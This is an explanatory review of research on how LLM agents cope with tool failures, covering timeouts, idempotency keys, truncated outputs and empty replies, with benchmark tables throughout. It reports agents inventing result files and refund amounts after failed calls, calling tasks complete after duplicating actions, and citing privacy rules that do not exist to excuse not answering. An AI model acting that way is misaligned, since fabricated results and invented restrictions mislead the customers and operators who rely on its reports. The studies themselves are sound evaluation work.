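A permanent fault in this experiment affects every tool. In the refund task, the agent would get an error from `get_order_total`, then the same kind of error from `get_invoice` and every other tool it tried. No substitute exists, so the right response is to stop and report. Most runs with a fault had a permanent explicit error, so the 60% fall in the task-completion score largely measures how much of the work an agent can do without tools.

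In two of Iannillo and colleagues' tasks, an answer from memory scored higher than a report that the tool had failed. In the map task, the agent explained that it couldn't query the search tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In a task about upcoming AI conferences, the agent's tool calls also failed, but it answered from memory and scored 9.4 out of 10.

After a faulty call, agents called a different tool 57% of the time, called the same tool again 21% of the time, and stopped calling tools and finished 22% of the time. The framework affected how often they switched tools. An agent that planned its tool calls in rounds switched after 68% of failures, compared with 33% for agents built with LangChain or OpenAI's toolkit.

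The agents were poor at recognizing that a fault was permanent. In the reasoning traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the planning agent never distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one. One LangChain agent wrote "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop." but kept retrying until it ran out of turns.

### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues claim that larger models are no more fault tolerant. They compared OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. For each run, they measured how much of its performance the model kept by dividing its score with faults by its score without them. The difference in this ratio, larger model minus smaller, was −0.009 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.37, *p* = 0.96).

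That interval is too wide to support the claim. Average scores with faults were about 40% of those without, so an advantage of 0.37 would nearly double the share of its score that a model keeps. The high *p*-value means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference. Iannillo and colleagues say they can't exclude a "modest" effect, but their interval doesn't exclude a large one either.

With faults, the larger model also completed a smaller share of its runs than the smaller model, 91.1% against 95.6%. The gap was half as large without faults. Nearly all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit, so some may have been unfinished because the model was too slow. When it finished, its answers scored higher than the smaller model's, 3.68 against 3.26.

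The experiment would be a poor test of the claim even with more data. The two models scored almost the same on clean runs (8.37 and 8.13), so they differed little in ability. And if every tool is broken for the whole run, a more capable model has few ways to use its ability. A better test would leave one valid route open and measure which models find it.

### The same error in a different place

An error normally reaches the model as a tool result. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (*Same Error, Different Recovery*, 2026) tested whether the model acts differently when the same error appears elsewhere in the conversation. They sorted errors by the right next action: repeating the call after a transient error, sending a corrected call after a fixable one, and stopping and telling the user after an unrecoverable one. They left out ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, for which no single response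 is right. All the tools in the controlled scenarios only read data, so retrying was harmless.

Eight open models each faced 60 scenarios per kind of error. The table shows how often they took the right next action when the error stayed in the tool result with no added advice.

| Model | Repeated after a transient error | Corrected a fixable error | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
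| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B seems to stop after nearly every error, and Llama-3.1-8B seems to call the tool again after nearly every error. A test that used only permission refusals, where stopping is correct, would therefore suggest that Qwen3-8B handles errors perfectly and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. Testing only rate limits, where calling again is correct, would reverse that result. A test needs errors with different correct responses to show whether a model's response depends on the error.

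Woo and colleagues then added a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure was temporary and that retrying should work. When this sentence was at the end of the tool result, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repeated the call in every transient case, but Qwen3-8B did so in only 8% of them. They next removed the failed call from the conversation and described it, with the same guidance, in a note at the end of the user's message. All eight models then repeated the call every time.

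Moving the error without adding guidance also made most models retry, but sometimes they retried when they shouldn't have. After unrecoverable errors, Qwen2.5-7B stopped only 30% of the time instead of 100%. The new position appears to make a tool call more likely whether or not it is the right choice, and the guidance corrects for that.

Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the normal format, but after only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B continued in all 60 cases, even when the text included "Do not call any tool again." Llama-3.3-70B stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed it in a new user message.

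These high scores measure whether the model follows advice, because the guidance gives it the answer. Only the table above measures unaided choice. The scenarios were also short and artificial. When Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points in recorded sessions of a coding agent, the best format led to the right action in only 56% to 58% of cases, though this was 34 percentage points better than leaving the error unchanged.

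In another test, a coding agent worked on six small projects in which it had to download data, save a result and run tests. The data service refused every request with a 403 error and a message that a token was required, so any result file the agent saved was invented. With the normal error format, it saved one in 5 of 12 runs. A keyword search counted 7 runs as honest reports of the problem, but one of those claimed that the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two left an invented file behind. With the note in a new user message, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs, made only one request in each and invented nothing. The sample is small, but an invented result is worse than a failed task because someone may later use it.

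A model's retry rate therefore depends partly on the harness. Two studies could test the same model with the same 503 error and get different results because their harnesses present errors differently, so a study should publish the exact messages the model received.

### From handling errors to being reliable

It is tempting to treat an agent that copes well with errors as a reliable agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give reasons to doubt this. They measure reliability with twelve metrics, and only one, fault robustness, concerns failed tools:

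*R* = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

The metric measures how much an agent loses to faults, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. An agent that solves 40% of tasks with or without faults scores a perfect 1, while one that solves 90% without faults and 81% with them scores 0.9, even though the second agent completes about twice as many tasks when tools fail.

The other metrics include whether the agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how much damage its mistakes do. After testing 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues identified consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of work, and injecting errors measures neither. Gupta also found that Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions were reworded and included distractions, a weakness unrelated to tools.

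Handling an error better may not even improve success on the task where it occurs. Woo and colleagues built their note into the software that runs the model. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 10 to 14 points but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, where the final state depends on a whole conversation. Agents also need to recognize a reason to retry, and Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that they often accepted faulty data as valid when they first saw it and built their answers on it.

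A test with explicit errors is more informative when the agent handles them badly than when it handles them well. Explicit errors are a large share of the problems that developers report, and brief outages are routine. An agent that gives up at the first 503 will fail some of its users, even if it does everything else well. An agent that invents a result after a 403 can't be trusted with tasks where access might be refused.

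## Timeouts and lost replies

After a timeout, the agent knows that no reply arrived in time but not what the call did. If `issue_refund` times out for order 4471, the request may never have reached the service, or the service may have paid the refund and only the reply was lost. The service may also still be working on the request and pay the refund a minute later.

For a read such as `get_order_total`, the difference hardly matters. For `issue_refund`, the agent's next step decides how much money the customer ends up with:

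| The first call | Payment record just after the timeout | Agent stops | Agent repeats the call | Agent repeats it with the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | No refund | €0 | €84.50 | €84.50 |
| Paid, but the reply got lost | Refund of €84.50 | €84.50 | €169 | €84.50 |
| Is still running | No refund | €84.50, a little later | €169 | €84.50 |

### Idempotency and the safe sequence

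A request is *idempotent* if repeating it has the same effect as making it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but repeating a payout of 84.50 euros sends the money twice. Some refund tools are designed to be safe to repeat. The one in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) takes the number of the original charge and rejects a second refund of that charge.

For other tools, the usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to the request, such as `refund-4471`. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and pays nothing more. With a key, the agent can handle a timeout like this:

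1. Before the first call, the agent or the harness creates a key for this refund and saves it.
2. After the timeout, the agent reads the payment record. If the refund is there, it stops.
3. If the refund isn't there, the agent repeats the call with the same key and the same amount.
4. If the tool accepts no key, the agent waits until the first request can no longer take effect and any refund would be visible, then reads the record again. If it can't know when that is, it asks a person.

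*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives the rule behind this sequence. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the first attempt has ended without effect in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. An empty payment record doesn't meet the second condition, because the request could still be running. Under this rule, an agent that repeats the refund without a key has made a mistake, even if the first call never arrived and the customer gets the right amount.

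The key has to identify the intended action. If the harness computes it from the arguments alone, two legitimate refunds of 20 euros on the same order will get the same key, and the second will be treated as a repeat. If the harness also includes the time of the call, a later repeat of one refund may get a new key and be processed as a second refund.

### Three faults behind one message

To test this ability, a tester needs at least three versions of the same timeout. In one, the injector blocks the call. In another, it runs the tool but discards the reply. In the third, it returns the timeout notice first and runs the tool later. The notice's text and the waiting time must be the same in every version, so that the agent can't guess which one it faces.

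Li built a sandbox of this kind with six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. A ledger records every effect, so the scoring needs no judge model. The agents responded to a timeout in much the same way whether or not the write had happened. Their first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs that differed only in this respect, compared with 82% for two runs of the same case.

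The table shows how often an action happened more than once. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Injected fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost after the write | 0.5% | 18% |
| HTTP 500 error after a successful write | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, write takes effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success message, but the network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

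By contrast, when the request had never run, agents completed 99% of tasks and duplicated an action in only 0.6%. An injector that always blocks the call, like the one in Gupta's pseudocode, would therefore reveal almost no failures. It would miss the duplicated actions of GPT-4.1, an older model, which completed 98% of tasks when the request hadn't run but duplicated actions in 83% of runs where all or part of the write had gone through before the error. (Li could run only 87% of the planned cases with this model.) A test that applies timeouts only to read calls is weaker still, because an agent can pass it by blindly repeating every call.

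The last row of the table involves no error, so the agent has no reason to check anything. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

The frontier models' 0.5% also depends partly on the instructions. Each task ended with a request to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed this request for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that an immediate check can resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

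*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on timing in twelve business workflows, such as renewing a subscription. Its simplest setup repeats a failed call up to three times. Of the tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 could do cleanly, this setup recovered 78% when the fault came before the write and 21% when the reply was lost afterwards. The difference is 57 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 85). The interval is wide because there are only twelve workflows.

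That 21% looks far worse than Li's result for the same fault, probably because Sah and colleagues' setup repeats the call without first reading the record, whereas Li's agents could read it. Li also tried automatic retries in the software beneath the model, a common default in programs that call web services. Across four models, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the retries created duplicates before any result reached the model.

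Sah and colleagues also interrupted writes halfway in four multi-step workflows. Repeating the call recovered none of 310 runs. Adding keys recovered none of 315, because a key for one call can't repair a half-finished sequence. Checking before repeating the call recovered one of the four workflows.

### When checking first isn't enough

Reading the record before retrying is good practice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a wrapper that enforces it. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper checks whether the intended change has happened and repeats the call only if the check finds that it hasn't. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another, using the same small Gemini model and 25 runs per setting. The comparison favors the wrapper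 because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking.

Checking the record for a payment can fail when the first request is still running. Suppose a payment service issues a refund 90 seconds after the request, and the refund takes another 120 seconds to appear in the record, for a total of 210 seconds. An agent that knows about the 120-second lag might wait that long, find no refund and issue another. In Li's experiment, 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating a late write, and all 123 caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the full documented lag, counting from the error.

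Li proves that no amount of checking solves this in general. If the first request never ran, an agent can guarantee the refund within some time *T* only by sending the request again. But if the first request takes effect later than *T* plus the lag of the payment record, such an agent sees the same things up to the moment of the retry. It therefore retries in this case too, and the customer gets both refunds, 169 euros in total. An agent can avoid this only by waiting for a known deadline, using a key, or sometimes leaving the job undone or handing it to someone else.

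In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout when publishing a LinkedIn post, listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. The first post then appeared at 90 seconds. GPT-6 Astra got the same fault but asked the on-call operator, and the post went out once. Astra had the lowest duplicate rate on late writes, at 25%. Grok 4.7 had the highest rate of the frontier models, at 72%.

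Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes they had no way to read back, compared with 28% to 31% of unprotected writes they could read back. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the operator. The lower rate may overstate how well asking works in practice, because Li's simulated operator knows the truth and answers after 15 minutes.

Waiting works if the service has a short, known time limit. Li first fixed the delay at 90 seconds and tested a rule to wait 120 seconds plus the record's lag before checking. Exactly-once success rose from 39% to 99%. Li then drew delays at random between 40 seconds and two hours. Even with a rule to wait an hour, success reached 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes. When every write accepted a key, the same models reached 92% in under a minute.

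### How agents use keys

Those models mostly used the keys without being told to. When Li offered a key on every write, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates from late writes fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 retries where the first request had carried no key, and from two retries where the agent made up a new key.

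The service must also support the key. In Sah and colleagues' test, only three of the twelve workflows used a service that supported keys. Sending keys in every workflow therefore reduced the share of runs with duplicates only from 53% to 45% for two small Llama models. After they added support to all twelve, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on 97% of the tasks they could complete when no fault was injected, and created no duplicates.

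The wording of a prompt can lead an agent to retry with the wrong key after a timeout. Liu and colleagues gave GPT models a timeout, a valid original key and one extra, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time. The study covers only four software tasks, with one decision in each and the models' reasoning turned off, so it shows that the weakness exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

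Readers of an agent's final report will seldom learn that the agent duplicated an action. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they did so.

### What idempotency leaves unsolved

Preventing a second refund doesn't show whether the first one went through. Xu separated these two problems by testing the harness with stored responses instead of a live model. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered 24 constructed cases twice, and Xu replayed all 96 responses in every trial. The cases used three actions: adding an alert to a list, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case to a new state if it was still in the expected old one.

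Xu injected ten kinds of fault:

- invalid authorization
- crashes at three points: after the harness had recorded its plan to act, just before the action, and after the action but before the harness recorded it as finished
- a reply that got lost or came late
- failures to save the evidence of an action or to record its completion
- a pause or forced stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the saved evidence

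The full harness writes each planned action to a log, sends a stable key that the target system checks, and, after a fault, queries the target to find out what happened. Three simpler harnesses lack these protections. Xu also removed parts of the full harness one at a time. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the counts below are for each operating system.

After crashes and repeated requests, the simpler harnesses duplicated the action in 117 of 200 trials and the full harness in none. In a separate experiment on lost and late replies, the simpler harnesses duplicated it in 66 of 100 trials and the full harness again in none. All the duplicates in that experiment involved alerts or tickets. The third action, moving a case, was not duplicated because a case that has already moved no longer meets the condition for moving it.

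Lost replies and late replies each led to 33 duplicates in 50 trials. A late reply is therefore as risky as a missing one if the harness has already timed out and resent the request.

In 200 trials with crashes before the action, neither the full harness nor the version without the log recorded an action as complete when it hadn't happened. But the full harness recovered from all 300 faults, while the version without the log recovered from only 200. In another 170 trials, the version without the log left every action that had taken effect without a record of completion. This last result is almost true by definition, since that version has nowhere to record completion.

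The main evidence for Xu's title comes from the version that keeps the log and the keys but never queries the target for the outcome. This version produced no duplicates, but when a crash followed the action, it could not determine in any of 100 trials whether the action had happened. The full harness could determine this in every trial. The pattern was the same for lost and late replies.

This seems to contradict Li, who proves that resending a request with the same key until an answer arrives is enough. The difference is that Xu's harness does not resend an unfinished action, so once it also stops querying the target, it cannot determine the outcome. A key makes a retry safe, but the harness must still have the key after a crash and then either resend the request or query the target.

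Because of these protections, the full harness completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also does not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 faults in saving evidence left the action unresolved.

Xu's thousands of trials reuse only 24 cases, so the evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. One author built both the harness and the target, and the data aren't public. Xu designed the experiment on lost and late replies after seeing the first results, because the original trials hadn't recorded which of the two faults occurred. No model was running, so the trials can't show whether an agent would wait for a slow reply, check the record or send the refund again.

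## Malformed, partial and reformatted outputs

A tool can also reply on time and without an error message, but with text that is damaged, incomplete or in an unexpected format. Sometimes the reply still contains the correct data, and the agent only has to read it properly. In other cases part of the data is missing, and the agent may have no way to tell.

### Four faulty replies about one order

Suppose order 4471 consists of a kettle for 48.50 euros and a toaster for 36.00 euros. Besides `get_order_total`, the refund agent can call `list_order_items`, which returns each item with its price. The table shows a fault in the item list and three faults in the total.

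| Fault | Text that reaches the model | Visible from the form alone? | Result of careless reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that no longer parses | `{"order_id": 4471, "tot` | Yes | No total, unless the agent invents one |
| Renamed and nested field | `{"order_id": 4471, "amount": {"net": 71.01, "gross": 84.50}}` | Only if the agent knows the old format | Refund of €71.01 |
| Changed unit | `{"order_id": 4471, "total": 8450, "currency": "EUR"}` | Barely: the decimal point is gone | Refund of €8,450 |
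| List cut short | `{"order_id": 4471, "items": [{"name": "kettle", "price": 48.50}]}` | No | Refund of €48.50 |

Broken text is usually easy to spot, but repairing it can hide the fault. If a reply is cut off partway through a number and ends at `"total": 84`, a harness that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing bracket will give the agent a valid reply with the wrong total, 84 euros.

A script that looks for `total` would fail if the field were renamed. A language model can infer that `gross` is what the customer paid, but it can also choose `net`, the price before tax, and refund 13.49 euros too little.

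The amount is the best clue that the unit has changed. An agent with access to the item list could detect the change, because 8,450 euros is an implausible total for a kettle and a toaster. Whether 8450 causes an error also depends on the payment tool, since the agent can pass the number on unchanged if `issue_refund` now expects cents too.

The shortened list is the hardest case because its syntax, field names and values are all correct, including the kettle's price of 48.50 euros. The agent goes wrong when it assumes the list is complete and adds up the prices. Asking again may not help, since a tool with a fixed limit will return the same short list. A field such as `"item_count": 2` or a link to the next page would show that items are missing, so a tester who shortens a list must decide whether to keep them.

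### How results get cut in practice

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then reports them as "the records". The audit uses the term "silent amplification" for this process, in which a limit that does little harm in the tool becomes a more serious error when the agent treats partial output as complete evidence.

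The harness may also cut long results to stop them from filling the model's context. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 720 runs of a harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), which broke every result it cut. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field from the same replies reached it in 99.3%.

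A truncation rule that cut only between records kept every field at every length. This solves the syntax problem, but if such a rule drops records without a notice, the agent receives a valid but incomplete list instead of visibly broken text, which could leave it worse off.

Truncation notices change what agents do. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 of these notices among 56,164 tool results from 600 runs of coding agents. When the notice included advice on how to narrow the search, agents narrowed it in 76.9% of 468 cases. When the notice only marked the cut, they did so in 44.0% of 50 cases. The advice may not explain the whole difference, because different commands may have led to the two kinds of notice.

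*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a finding by Petrova and colleagues that agents rarely request the rest of an over-long reply. A coding agent that needs one function can instead narrow its search to that function's name, but an agent that adds up an order has to fetch every item.

### ToolBench-X

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, introduced ToolBench-X, a benchmark with 1,106 tasks and 4,956 tools. The tasks cover seven areas, including shopping, finance and health. Tian and colleagues built them in four steps:

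1. A language model wrote a scenario, a task with one correct answer, and working Python tools to solve it.
2. They altered the tools to introduce one of five kinds of fault, which they call hazards.
3. A program checked that the original tools produced the correct answer and that the altered tools still left a route to it.
4. Five reviewers checked the tasks and removed or repaired unsuitable ones.

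Because every task has a recovery path, stopping never counts as success, even with an honest explanation. Applied to the refund, the five hazards would look like this:

- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation. It may use a new field name, or give the total as 8450 cents.
- **Output drift:** the value is available but has a different form, such as the text `"84.50 EUR"` or a nested field.
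- **Invocation error:** the agent makes the right call, but software between the agent and the tool loses or changes an argument, such as the order number.
- **Execution failure:** a valid call reaches the tool, which then times out or crashes.
- **Cross-source conflict:** the answer depends on several sources, such as the order service and the invoice, whose replies are incomplete or disagree.

The table shows the share of tasks that each of the twelve models solved.

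| Model | Overall | Output drift | Specification drift | Execution failure | Cross-source conflict | Invocation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.513 | 0.750 | 0.468 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.453 | 0.727 | 0.518 | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.468 | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.272 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.420 | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.373 | 0.318 |
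| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking on | 0.419 | 0.602 | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.416 | 0.572 | 0.418 | 0.396 | 0.354 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.410 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.403 | 0.617 | 0.475 | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking off | 0.372 | 0.572 | 0.426 | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.359 | 0.527 | 0.418 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.249 |
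| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.249 | 0.402 | 0.291 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.212 | 0.330 | 0.298 | 0.177 | 0.137 | 0.127 |

All twelve models scored highest on output drift and lowest on invocation errors, although MiniMax-M2.7 scored almost as low on execution failures. None of them is among the newest frontier models, such as those in Li's timeout tests, so the scores don't measure how well the best current agents perform.

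Tian and colleagues assigned a hazard only to tasks it suited, so each hazard has its own tasks, and accuracy alone doesn't show which hazard does more harm. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy was 0.58 with output drift, which reformats the output, and 0.26 with invocation errors, which lose arguments. If the models could solve 95% of the output-drift tasks and 63% of the invocation-error tasks with working tools, both hazards would have lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points.

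The paper includes a baseline with working tools, but only for 200 tasks and five models. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the hazards than without them, though short hints about the hazard recovered much of this loss. The paper doesn't break down the baseline comparison by hazard, so it can't show which one lowers accuracy the most.

The agents' instructions also made some hazards easier to handle than others. They told the agent to return a plain value, prefer fields such as `final_value`, and remove currency wrappers from numbers, which is much of what it needs to do to recover from output drift. But after a failed tool call, the instructions allowed only one retry without a hint.

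Comparing models on the same hazard is safer because they all faced the same tasks, though small gaps still mean little. GPT-5.4 scored 0.518 on specification drift and Doubao scored 0.468, but the scores imply 141 such tasks, so GPT-5.4 solved only seven more.

After the first failed tool response, the models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs. The strongest model retried often, but so did some of the weaker ones, so a high retry rate didn't reliably go with high accuracy. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools after the first error without recovering, which Tian and colleagues call "ineffective continuation".

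Longer tasks were usually harder. Doubao, for example, solved 57.7% of tasks with up to three tools and 46.2% of those with five or more. The two groups again contain different tasks, so factors other than length may contribute to the decline.

ToolBench-X has no separate category for lists that have been cut short, so agents' high scores on output drift don't show that they would notice if an item were missing from a list.

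Similar labels can also refer to different tests. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) injects "schema drift" as an explicit error such as "Unknown field 'X'", and the tool doesn't run. It also classes malformed replies as explicit errors, but its "partial" fault returns a valid reply with important fields emptied.

The small model Qwen3-4B solved 64.3% of the shop-service tasks with working tools, 11.5% with malformed replies, 14.9% with schema drift and 20.6% with partial data. In the standard setup, each call has a 40% chance of a fault and a run can contain up to five faults of different types, so these rates may partly reflect other faults in the same runs. The schema-drift result measures how the model responds to an error, not whether it reads a changed format correctly.

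### AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, studied five kinds of "tool noise", which they derived from logs of people using agents. In one of their examples, a tool correctly reports that an economy passenger may bring one bag. The altered versions are:

- a service failure, which returns a 503 error
- an incomplete reply, which leaves out the cabin class and the number of paid bags
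- wrong facts, such as first class and three bags
- a misleading note, which says that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags without a fee
- redundant information, such as timestamps and debugging data.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate these changes, and tuned its instructions to lower the performance of a strong reference model, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The results therefore probably overstate the harm from ordinary faults.

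The tests covered 24 models, some with thinking both on and off. Averaged over the 25 settings in the main results, tool noise lowered success from 64% to 42% on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On VitaBench, which includes delivery and in-store tasks, success fell from 41% to 32%, and on search questions it fell from 36% to 29%. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, also includes the effect of unclear or contradictory user messages. These messages did much less harm than tool noise on τ²-bench, where success fell only to 56%, but nearly as much on VitaBench, where it fell to 33%.

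Wang and colleagues also report results for each kind of noise. The table shows the averages over the 16 model settings they tested in all four types of task.

| Tool result | Airline | Retail | Delivery | In-store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72% | 72% | 48% | 55% |
| Service failure | 58% | 32% | 21% | 38% |
| Incomplete reply | 55% | 39% | 43% | 29% |
| Wrong facts | 71% | 48% | 42% | 51% |
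| Misleading note | 58% | 52% | 46% | 44% |
| Redundant information | 57% | 65% | 47% | 55% |

Each column, unlike the ToolBench-X results, compares different faults on the same type of task and includes a baseline with working tools. Wang and colleagues describe incomplete replies as relatively mild, which fits the delivery tasks, where they lowered scores by about 5 points, and Gupta's much smaller test, where partial replies seldom caused failures. It doesn't fit the in-store tasks, where incomplete replies did more harm than service failures in 13 of the 16 settings. With incomplete replies on those tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13%, while o3 fell only from 64% to 62%.

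The harm from an incomplete reply probably depends on what is missing. In the baggage example, if the passenger asks only how many bags are allowed, the agent can answer without the cabin class but not without the number of bags. An average for "incomplete replies" combines both situations, so low average harm doesn't mean that missing data is always harmless.

For most models, noise in the middle of a task lowered performance more than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents are more cautious early on and have fewer choices left near the end.

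The detailed scores may be unreliable. In the in-store tasks, each of the 16 settings has exactly the same success rate with redundant information as with unchanged results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking version of Qwen3-Max also have identical scores in every column. That is very unlikely in independent runs and suggests a copying error. The large drop for incomplete in-store replies is a reason to test missing data more carefully, but its size is uncertain.

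## Empty results and invented answers

A tool can also report success and return no data. The agent then has nothing to misread, but it still has to answer the customer.

### What an empty reply can mean

Suppose the refund agent calls `get_order_total` for order 4471, and the service reports success and returns `{}`. At least four explanations fit this reply.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Sensible next step |
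|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't exist | Other orders load normally, and neither the invoices nor the customer's order history includes 4471 | Tell the customer that no record turned up, and ask for the confirmation email |
| The query was wrong | The customer wrote 4417, or the service expects a prefix, as in `DE-4471` | Correct the call |
| The agent has no access to this order | The documentation explains that the service leaves out other branches' orders | Ask someone with access |
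| The service failed but reported success | Orders that certainly exist also come back empty, or a later call returns 84.50 | Try again later, and report the fault |

A quick check is to request an order known to exist, such as one the agent read a minute ago. If that order also comes back empty, the service has probably failed. If it loads normally, a general outage is unlikely, but order 4471 could still be missing or hidden.

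How strongly an empty reply points to a missing order depends on how often the service fails. Suppose 1% of the order numbers that customers give don't exist, and the service wrongly returns `{}` for 2% of the orders that do. After one empty reply, the probability that the order doesn't exist is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%.

An agent that told all these customers their orders didn't exist would be wrong about two times in three. If failures are transient and independent, a second empty reply raises the probability that an order doesn't exist from 34% to 96%. If they are permanent, the probability stays at 34%, because the second reply will be empty whether or not the order exists. An invoice is therefore better evidence than a second call.

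Sometimes the agent can't find out why a lookup returned nothing. A truthful answer describes the lookup and says the cause is unknown: "I looked up order 4471, but the system returned no data. I can't tell whether the number is wrong or the lookup failed, so I haven't issued a refund."

### Absence, amounts and excuses

An agent that writes "Order 4471 doesn't exist" because a lookup failed makes a false claim of absence, and a customer who is owed 84.50 euros may give up. "I found no order 4471" is safer because it only describes the search, though many customers would take it to mean the same thing.

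When an order lookup returns an empty result, an agent that writes "Your order came to 60 euros, and I've refunded it" has invented the amount. Either the shop or the customer loses money, and the payment record looks like that of any other refund.

An agent can also invent a reason for not answering, such as "I can't look up this order for privacy reasons." No money moves, but the customer has no reason to try again. The shop's staff may think the agent is following a privacy rule and not discover that the order service is broken.

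### Blaming a rule that doesn't exist

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, measured how often agents invent such reasons. The agents had 12 simulated business tools, for example for account balances, contracts and medical records, and received 30 routine requests. Each tool returned one of four replies with HTTP status 200, the code for success:

- an empty list
- `null` where the data should be
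- no data field, only the unexplained message `errorcode_x74`
- one record that contained nothing except an identifier.

Neither the agents' instructions nor the tool descriptions mentioned privacy or permissions, so an agent that cited a privacy rule had made it up. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. Singh ran every combination once, 480 runs in all, and excluded 84 that ended in technical errors. Most of these errors occurred because Llama agents kept calling tools until they hit a limit.

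A judge model found an invented restriction in one of the other 396 runs (0.25%). That case is doubtful because the agent claimed that the task "exceeds the limitations of the functions I have been given", which isn't a safety or privacy rule.

Singh then added a common kind of safety instruction, telling the agent to prioritize privacy and data security and not to share restricted or confidential information. Invented restrictions rose to 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved the medical-records tool, although only two of the 30 requests used it. Those two requests made up at most 32 runs, so agents invented a restriction in at least 28% of those runs. No request about finances or stock levels led to an invented restriction.

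The experiment had no runs with working tools, so it is unclear whether the empty replies caused the invented restrictions. With the safety instruction in place, an overcautious agent might have refused to share a patient's allergies even if the tool had returned them. The reported *p*-value, below 0.001, also depends on the runs being independent, but most of the invented restrictions came from the same two requests.

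The judge labeled 56.6% of the answers under neutral instructions as fabrication, but this figure should be read with even more caution because it doesn't show how often agents invented data. The judge was told to count "no transactions found" as fabrication, although that is a natural reading of an empty list, which a working service would also return for an account with no transactions. One answer passed as honest because the agent wrote that it was "unable to retrieve the profile", while another was labeled fabrication because the agent wrote that no profile data was available for that user.

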